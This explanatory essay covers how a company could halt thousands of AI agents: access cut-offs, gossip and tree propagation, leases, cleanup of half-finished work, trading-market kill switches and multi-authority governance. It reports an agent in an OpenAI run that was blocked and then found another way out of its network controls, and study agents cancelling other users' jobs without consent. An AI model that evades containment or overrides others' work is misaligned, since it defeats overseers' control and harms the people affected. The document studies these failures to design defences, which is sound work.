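Control Room stops agents by cutting off their access to the model, not by sending them a message. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job gets an identification number, which it must present each time it requests output from a model. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a monitoring system or a person has Control Room mark it as terminated, and the engine refuses its requests. This can take up to 35 seconds because the engine briefly stores Control Room's recent answers to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, the engine refuses all requests.

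OpenAI put the check there because its research jobs run on many different programs that change often, while the inference engines share a few uniform ones. An agent also can't ignore a refusal the way it could ignore an instruction. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the job's own process may keep running without the model. If an agent in the company has already started a program that sends 10,000 corrected invoices, cutting off the agent won't stop the program, so the company also has to cancel the login the program uses.

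Refusing everything during a failure means that a fault in one central service would halt all 10,000 agents. This is easy to accept for research, but if the agents keep a live system running, the company would need a backup for the service.

### Spreading an order through a tree or among peers

A company that runs models from several suppliers may have no single engine to control, so the halt order has to pass from agent to agent. In a tree with a span of 10, the order takes four steps to reach the workers, and if one superior just below the top fails, 1,000 workers don't receive it.

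Peers can instead forward the order at random. In each round, every agent that has the order sends it to one other agent picked at random from the whole population. At first nearly every message reaches an agent that doesn't have the order, so the number of informed agents doubles each round, and going from 1 to 10,000 takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13 rounds. Later, most messages go to agents that already have it. Once almost every agent is sending, each uninformed agent has about a 1/e (37%) chance of being missed in a round, so the number of uninformed agents shrinks by a factor of about e each round. Reaching the last few takes another ln 10,000, or about 9 rounds. The total for n agents is log₂ n + ln n, which here is 22.5, or about 23 rounds.

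| | Tree with a span of 10 | Random forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| Steps or rounds | 4 | About 23 |
| Messages | 11,110 | About 100,000 |
| If one in ten forwarding agents has failed | About 2,700 workers never get the order | About two more rounds |

The tree's four steps assume that each superior can message all ten subordinates at once. If each superior sends one message per round, as the peers do, the last worker waits 40 rounds. Software can send ten messages almost instantly, so the tree is normally faster, but only while its superiors are functioning.

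Both methods are slower with language-model agents, because an agent reads new messages only between steps. If each agent takes ten seconds to read and forward an order, the tree needs 40 seconds and the peers nearly four minutes. A small program beside each agent could forward the order in a tenth of a second, which would cut these times to 0.4 and 2.3 seconds, and could also block the agent's next action. The company could send every order through both the tree and the peers, and sign it so that a compromised agent can't halt every agent with a forged order.

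### Leases: when silence means stop

With both methods, an agent that misses the order carries on. The company can change this by requiring a current lease for every action, not just for claimed tasks. It then stops the agents by refusing to renew their leases. If a message gets lost or the network fails, the affected agents also stop. Control Room's stored answers work similarly, since each one permits a job to continue for a limited time.

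Software outside the agent has to enforce the lease's expiry, because an agent could overlook its own deadline. The figures in the table are for 10,000 agents that each renew their lease when half of it is left.

| Lease | Most changes after renewals end, at 7,000 an hour | Most actions at 1,000 a second | Renewals per second | Outage that stops nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 10 | 5,000 | 4,000 | Up to 2.5 seconds |
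| 35 seconds | 68 | 35,000 | 571 | Up to 17.5 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 583 | 300,000 | 67 | Up to 2.5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 7,000 | 3.6 million | 6 | Up to 30 minutes |

A short lease limits the damage but makes the agents more sensitive to ordinary faults. If 1% of renewal attempts fail at random, 35-second leases with one attempt per renewal would give the company about 494,000 needless stops a day. Allowing four attempts per renewal would reduce that to about one every two days. Repeated attempts don't help in a longer outage, because they all fail.

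The agents don't all need leases of the same length. The 500 deploying agents can break the live system, so a five-second lease may suit them, and it would require only 200 renewals a second. The 7,000 writing agents work in private areas and could have five-minute leases.

A lease shortens the time an order takes to spread, but does not by itself improve detection. The company could make renewal depend on recent evidence, for example by renewing the deploying agents' leases only if tests of the whole system had passed in the last 15 minutes. Releases would then also stop if the tests broke down.

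### Half-finished work

Suppose an agent is deploying a change to how ten servers round tax, and its lease runs out after the sixth. Six servers now use the new rule and four the old one, which may be worse than having all ten use either rule.

The company has to decide beforehand what should happen to each kind of action that a stop interrupts. A writing agent can leave an unfinished change where it is, since no customer uses it. A half-finished update should usually be rolled back to the old version. A refund that has left the bank but isn't yet in the accounts still has to be recorded, or another agent may pay it again. Any extra time for finishing such steps adds to the exposure sum, so the company should allow it only for a short list of steps.

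The agent may have caused the problem, so ordinary software should clean up after it. The software can do this only if agents record each step before they take it. Each payment also needs a unique number, so that repeating the instruction doesn't pay the customer twice. An agent shouldn't start a 20-second step with only ten seconds left on its lease.

### Freeze, withdraw, then stop

When agents can create others, stopping only the agents on a list isn't enough. If a population of 10,000 doubles every ten minutes, about 410 new agents appear during a 35-second stop. If the stop order misses them, they can bring the population back to 10,000 in about 46 minutes.

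So the company should first freeze creation, including automatic restarts. Otherwise a watchdog like the one in the Salesforce system could restart the halted agents as if they had crashed. Next it should withdraw permissions, starting with payments and access to the live system, which also disables any programs the agents have left running. Then it can stop the agents themselves and compare the register with what is running. The freeze and the withdrawal are changes to central software, so they can take effect within the same second if harm is already under way.

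In Control Room, one job number can cover many agents, so a new copy working under a terminated job also gets no output. The order of steps therefore matters less, provided that a copy can't register its own job.

### How much to stop

| What the engineers know | What to stop |
|---|---|
| The fault began in one task | The agent that had the task and all its descendants |
| The fault appeared in several branches after an update | Every agent on the new version |
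| The fault is in something agents share, such as a login or a network rule | Every agent that can use it |
| Nobody knows the cause | Everything, then release groups as engineers clear them |

OpenAI widened its stop in this way in September. It ended the affected run. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the company then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had checked the repair and tested the system further. The gap was in the network controls, so any of those models might have found it.

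A wide stop often does less harm than it seems to. Halting all the company's agents for 20 minutes delays about 2,300 changes, which they can make later. Stopping the agents that keep the live system running is more harmful, so people or simple software must be able to run it without them. If the testing agents use a different model, they can look for the fault while every writing agent is idle.

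### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Electronic trading is the best-documented precedent, because trading firms have let fast software act unsupervised for decades and regulators have investigated the failures. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares.

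Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A technician had failed to copy new code onto one of its eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that switched the old code on. Knight had also moved the function that signaled to the old code that a customer's order was complete, so the server kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,480 a second. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $170,000 a second.

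From about 8:01, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The monitoring tool raised no alarms, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Nobody had written down when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so the technology team tried to repair it while it was trading. One attempt removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and they began to malfunction too. The company with 10,000 agents should stop a deploying agent before trying to fix it, even if the fix looks obvious.

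Knight even had a suitable limit of $2 million on the account's holdings, but the firm hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, an average of $2.5 million a second. An automatic block at $2 million would have acted within about a second, long before anyone could have understood the problem.

### Kill functions and trading halts

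EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of Regulation 2017/589, requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the exchanges it uses. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. Without such labels, it could only stop everything. Similarly, a company that doesn't record each AI agent's parent and version could only stop all of its agents.

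In *Kill functionality* (2017), the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, allows a mixture of switches and procedures instead of a single button, as long as one decision can withdraw all orders or any subset of them.

Exchanges have their own kill function. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), they can cancel a member's orders if the member is technically unable to do so and asks them to, if there are erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension.

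US stock markets halt all trading when the S&P 500 share index falls 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous day's close, according to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). The first two halts last at least 15 minutes, and the third lasts for the rest of the day. The exchange decides in advance which waiting orders to keep and which to cancel, and traders can still withdraw orders during the halt. Shares then reopen through auctions. The company's agents would need a gradual restart too, since thousands of copies restarting at once may all pick the same task or server.

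Four of these halts occurred in March 2020, one of them just a second after the market opened. A group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges were judging their own system, and the index still closed 12% down on one of those days. But a halt only has to give people time to think, and fixed triggers meant nobody had to argue about when to call one.

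| Safeguard in trading | Where it sits | Equivalent for the company's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each order and on total exposure | In the firm's software, before the order leaves | Automatic checks on permissions, spending and rates |
| Kill function | The firm | A halt order for a branch, a version or everyone |
| The exchange's kill function | Outside the firm | A bank or cloud provider refusing the company's agents |
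| Market-wide halt | All exchanges together | No established equivalent |

Stopping AI agents differs from stopping trading in several ways. All of a trading firm's orders go to a limited number of exchanges in standard formats, whereas agents send emails, edit files and start programs. Stopping an agent may leave a task half done, which isn't a problem when cancelling an unexecuted order. Markets have one widely accepted index to trigger a halt, while a company running agents would have to choose its own measures, such as failed payments or refunds per minute, and take them from a source the agents can't alter.

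Knight's router also couldn't look for a way around a block. The agent in OpenAI's September run tried a direct connection, was blocked, and then found another way out. A stop for agents therefore has to work even if they don't cooperate, and the company has to test it against agents that are trying to get past it.

The Working Group recommended that important trading firms check every year that they can process halt messages and resume afterwards. The company could run its own drills by stopping one branch each month without warning its engineers, then counting the actions the agents took after the order. If the count is much higher than the exposure sum predicts, some agents are probably acting through a route that the halt order doesn't reach.

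## One authority or many: who should hold control

A company can stop its own agents, but not those of others it deals with. Customers may use agents to check and pay the company's invoices, and the bank that handles its refunds may use agents too, but no single authority is in charge of them all.

### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues classify a population of agents by the least governance that any two of its members share. A company's own agents are under singular governance, because one organisation controls them all. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules but each still controls its own agents, as when sellers join an online marketplace. Open environments have no common rules, and Reid and colleagues advise organisations to assume that any stranger's agent may be hostile.

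The table shows what remains of the four control tasks in each tier.

| Task | Singular | Federated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning work | One organisation assigns everything | Owners direct their own agents and contract with each other | Owners direct only their own agents |
| Permitting actions | One organisation sets every permission | Owners set permissions within the common rules | Owners decide only what their own agents do and whom they deal with |
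| Checking results | One organisation can read every log and test the whole system | Owners read their own logs and rely on shared records and joint tests for the rest | Owners check their own agents and treat everything else as unverified |
| Stopping agents | One organisation can stop them all | Owners stop their own agents, and the shared platform can suspend any participant | Owners stop their own agents, and nobody can stop the whole population |

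The company's ability to assign work is weakened least, because it never needed to give its customers' agents work, and its ability to stop agents is weakened most. A system can also change tier without anyone deciding to change it. If customers start sending agents to make their complaints, the company's support agents will be dealing with software the company doesn't govern.

Mistakes also become harder to undo. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it during negotiations. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Within one organisation, the owner could cancel the order, but here the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The marketplace could prevent such cases by making both agents confirm their authority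 just before they close a deal, or by giving buyers time to withdraw.

### One agent for everyone or one each

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, measured what a group loses when each person sends a separate agent. In one arrangement, a single coordinator served every user. In another, each user had an agent, and the agents could message one another. The researchers compared these in 77 scenarios, using up to five models, in four environments:

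- Between 4 and 16 researchers' agents ran jobs overnight on a shared computing budget that was too small for all of them.
- Four users' agents each tried to get a software repair merged before a deadline, with too little testing capacity for all four.
- Between 17 and 52 callers' agents dealt with a fully booked clinic, which could fit in urgent patients only by moving routine appointments.
- Between 4 and 16 people's agents arranged a shared meal or trip, and one person had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish.

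In the table, the first figure is for Claude Opus 5 and the second for Claude Sonnet 5. The scores are percentages of the best possible result.

| Environment | Separate agents | Coordinator | Separate agents with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30 / 12 | 64 / 32 | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users, but not with 16 |
| Software repairs | 81 / 78 | 92 / 93 | 97 / 97 |
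| Clinic | 70.5 / 65.3 | 84.3 / 74.2 | 95.3 / 91.8 |
| Meals and trips | About half the coordinator's rate | – | 79 / 72 of every 100 failed runs succeeded when repeated |

Separate agents did worse in all four environments, but for different reasons. In the computing-budget environment, many agents never did anything, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% to 10% as groups grew from 4 to 16 agents. No agent was responsible for deciding which jobs mattered most. Adding a lead with no jobs of its own improved the groups' results at every size, even when the lead could only give advice.

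In the clinic, the agents often had the information they needed but didn't act on it. When facts arrived over several calls, some agent eventually had every fact about the patient's urgency in 80% of the cases that Opus 5's agents missed. Many of its agents booked a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. Groups without a lead did better than the coordinator when they were clearly instructed to book urgent patients the same day. Opus 5's agents also did better when they couldn't message each other (81.0% against 69.5%), probably because they could still read shared patient notes.

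In the meal and trip tasks, agents often completed the order too early. In at least 94% of completed runs, someone had sent the request to the agent placing the order, but the agent had the message in its context in only 47% to 67%. Letting only a lead place orders made almost no difference, since the lead could still miss the message. When the researchers reran the failed runs, Opus 5's groups succeeded in 45.5% with no change, 47.4% with a lead, and 73.1% with a platform rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

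These results are a good argument for coordination but a weaker one for a single authority. A coordinator needs everyone's information, which researchers in one laboratory can share more easily than competing companies can. Someone also has to decide whose work counts most, which the researchers did when they scored the jobs. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher, so the group's score may rise even when some members have good reason to complain.

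### Why the environment matters

The order-blocking rule changed the agents' environment without changing the agents. Bariach and Law think AI safety needs much more work of this kind. They describe a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten carry on and return with a catch. Next time, fewer boats may turn back. Bariach and Law still want developers to make each model safe, but a population will always include some agents with different values, and safe agents may lose out to them.

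The company can't solve this by telling only its own agents to use a shared service sparingly, because other companies' agents can take what its agents leave. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing quotas, prices or rationing for everyone who uses the service.

They also relay a warning from Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). Specialised agents could jointly have a dangerous ability that none of them has alone, so testing each agent separately wouldn't reveal it. Tomašev and colleagues propose mapping which agents influence which others and looking for places where abilities concentrate.

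*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) gives another reason to look beyond the agents themselves. However well a developer trains a model, strangers can't be sure that anyone will answer for what it does if a user tells it to break the law. The paper proposes shared technical systems outside the agents, such as ones that link each agent to a person or company.

### Identity, reputation, liability and entry

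Suppose an unfamiliar agent asks the company for a $4,000 refund on behalf of a customer. An identity rule would require the agent to show a credential linking it to a person or company. The company could then check that this is the customer who paid, that the customer still authorises the agent, and whom to contact if something goes wrong. Reid and colleagues say the technical standards for this are mature, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Part of such a system already exists for payments. Since January 2026, Mastercard's Agent Pay has let merchants and banks in Australia see when an agent, rather than the cardholder, makes a purchase.

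A credential shows who is responsible for an agent but not whether they are honest. A reputation system would add a record of past dealings. The record deters cheating only if it is worth more to the agent's owner than they would gain by cheating. If the owner expects $1,000 in future profit from a good record, the record makes a $50 fraud unattractive but not a $4,000 one. The company could accept a good record as enough for small refunds and ask for a deposit on larger ones. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, doubt that reputation suits language-model agents, because the agents lack the grounding it needs. For instance, an owner can put a different model behind the same name, and the old record then reveals little about the agent's next deal.

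Liability rules make someone pay for harm, which gives that person a reason to prevent it. If one job in 100 costs other people $10,000, an owner who always has to pay should be willing to spend up to $100 a job on prevention. If victims can trace only one case in five, the figure falls to $20. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) explains that tracing is difficult because agents can copy themselves, split, merge and disappear. A register of copies would help, since a victim would need to identify only the owner, not the particular copy.

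It would help less when the harm comes from several owners' agents acting together. In the earlier example, one agent deleted old billing logs and another made refunds depend on them. If two companies had owned these agents, each could truthfully have said that its change worked as intended. As Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* points out, liability law is designed for cases with one actor, one action and one harm. The companies could agree beforehand to share such losses, perhaps in proportion to how much each uses the common system.

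Liability also has to fall on people, because fines don't deter agents. Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Lawmakers and suppliers differ on who should be liable. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a bill, announced by two US senators in October 2026, that could make both builders and business users of agents liable, even criminally, when the agents hack something. One large supplier's terms, however, make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

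An entry rule decides which agents may use a service. A bank could require a credential, a deposit and a passed safety test, and expel agents that later break its rules. Of the four kinds of rule, this one can most directly block an action beforehand, but it also gives the owner of a popular service power over its rivals. JOLT Digest reports that in November 2025 Amazon sent the AI company Perplexity a cease-and-desist demand over Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet. Whatever the merits of that dispute, a shop that runs its own agent has a commercial reason to keep other agents out.

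### The danger of a single chain of command

One authority over every agent would solve most of these problems, because it could assign identities, settle disputes and stop every agent at once. But whoever held it would command a workforce that doesn't refuse orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made this objection in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some could refuse, whereas AI systems could do the same work without that check.

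The same danger exists on a smaller scale. Suppose an executive wants to overcharge the company's customers and needs 500 employees to take part. If each independently has a 1% chance of refusing or reporting it, the chance that none of them does is only 0.7% (0.99⁵⁰⁰). If 500 copies of one model do the work instead and all respond alike, that chance is 99%.

Developers can train models to refuse unlawful orders, which would raise the executive's risk. But someone who controls the weights may be able to train the refusals away, and someone who assigns the work can divide the fraud into tasks that look harmless. Agents should be able to refuse to act but never refuse to stop, because otherwise a safeguard against bad leaders would make it harder to halt agents that misbehave.

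A single authority can also do harm without bad intent. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. A model's supplier can thus stop agents across many owners, which is useful in an emergency, but one order to that supplier can also disrupt customers who did nothing wrong and had no say in the decision.

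People may not notice smaller abuses. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, describes a marketplace that Anthropic ran for 69 of its employees, where Claude agents bought and sold on their behalf. In two simulated runs, the same broken bicycle sold for $65 with a stronger model as the agent and $38 with a weaker one. In a survey, people with weaker agents seemed unaware that they had done worse, and rated their deals about as fair as other participants rated theirs. An authority that decided who got which model could therefore favour some people for a long time before anyone complained.

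### The danger of dispersed control

If every owner controls only its own agents, there is no top position for anyone to seize. But when a harm involves more than one owner, nobody can stop all of it. Dickinson Wright reports that an attack involving hundreds of packages hit RubyGems, a public software registry, in May 2026, and that independent researchers later linked it to OpenAI agents. RubyGems couldn't halt another company's agents, so it had to pause signups.

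The problem gets worse as the number of owners grows. Suppose agents belonging to 20 companies are damaging a shared service, and each company has a 90% chance of stopping its own within an hour. If the companies act independently, the chance that all 20 succeed in that time is 12% (0.9²⁰). With 50 companies, it is 0.5%. If the agents can copy themselves, those left running by one slow company may be enough to start the damage again.

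In some cases no owner even has an obvious reason to stop. Baronchelli recalls two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs, each following its rule, tracked each other's prices in 2011 until a textbook on flies cost $23,698,655.93. That price was too absurd to do much harm, but smaller increases can go unnoticed. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms, even though the algorithms couldn't communicate.

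Stock exchanges handle such cases with halts that apply to every trader. Reid and colleagues find no equivalent that works across agent platforms. No standards body has brought the operators together to create one, and it isn't clear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone's business by mistake.

### Several authorities with separate powers

Polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities operate in the same field, lies between these two positions. The idea owes much to Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that users had managed themselves, in some cases for centuries. Such shared resources can last without a single ruler, and according to Reid and colleagues, monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that rise with repeated offences help them do so.

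Several writers now recommend something similar for agents. The Berkman Klein Center's *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (2026) summarises a proposal by Virgilio Almeida and coauthors for polycentric governance that keeps people involved. Baronchelli expects a worse outcome by default, in which a few platforms each govern their own agents tightly and nobody can settle disputes between them. Having several authorities is therefore not enough unless they have different powers over the same agents, so that one can act when another fails or abuses its position.

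For the company's agents, the powers could look like this:

| Authority | Main power | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Assign work and stop its own agents | Control other owners' agents or approve its own audit |
| The bank and other services | Refuse entry or hold a transaction | Direct the agents' work |
| The model's supplier | Cut off agents that misuse the model | Reach agents that run on other weights |
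| An independent auditor | Read the logs and test the whole system | Give the agents orders |
| A regulator or court | Order a lasting halt and settle disputes | Act without giving reasons or allowing an appeal |

This arrangement does fairly well against the executive who wants to overcharge customers. All the company's agents may obey, but the bank can hold the payments and the auditor can find the false invoices. But this protection depends on the authorities being truly independent of one another. If the bank and the auditor check transactions with the same model that the company uses, all three may miss the same fraud. One corporation could also own the model, the cloud service and the marketplace, and then three of the authorities would answer to the same chief executive.

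The arrangement works less well against harm caused by many owners' agents. Suppose agents from 30 owners flood the company with false refund claims. The bank can hold the payouts, and if 25 of the owners use the same supplier's model, that supplier can cut them all off. The other five run downloaded weights on their own computers, and no supplier can recall those weights. The company would need help from the firms that host the computers, or from a court, which may take days.

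Different rules for starting and stopping would help with both dangers. Giving agents a new power, such as access to customers' bank accounts, could require approval from two authorities, while any single authority could order a temporary halt to activity within its reach. Suppose five authorities could each halt the same harmful activity, and each has a 60% chance of noticing it in time. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices in time is 99%.

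Letting any one authority order a halt leads to more false alarms. If each of five authorities has a 2% chance of ordering a needless halt in a given month, the company faces about a 10% chance of at least one. A halt could therefore expire after 24 hours unless a second authority confirms it, which would also stop a single authority from using halts to ruin a rival. This rule would fail if preventing the harm required a longer halt and the second authority was too slow to confirm it.

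Ostrom's cases only partly support this approach. The fishers and farmers in them usually knew one another, stayed in the same place and would suffer if the resource ran out, whereas an agent's owner may be anonymous, far away and ready to return under a new name. Penalties that rise with repeated offences need stable identities, so a credential system would have to come first.

Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* argues that AI could improve coordination so much that no central solution is necessary. Agents that can bargain easily may well settle many small disputes, such as who gets a server first. But *Levels of Social Orchestration for Agentic Systems* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) cites Ostrom for the point that some conflicts between individual and common interests can't be resolved by any market. Conflicts over stopping a fast-spreading harm are probably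 among them, since an owner who profits from the harm has little reason to bargain.

Parts of a layered system already exist. Biometric Update describes the UN as a forum for coordination, with standards bodies writing technical requirements, governments enforcing laws and independent evaluators checking compliance. It is still unsettled who may enforce what. Until the operators agree on a joint halt, the company must be able to block all outside agents on its own. It should keep a separate channel for human customers, so that blocking the agents doesn't cut off the people they represent.
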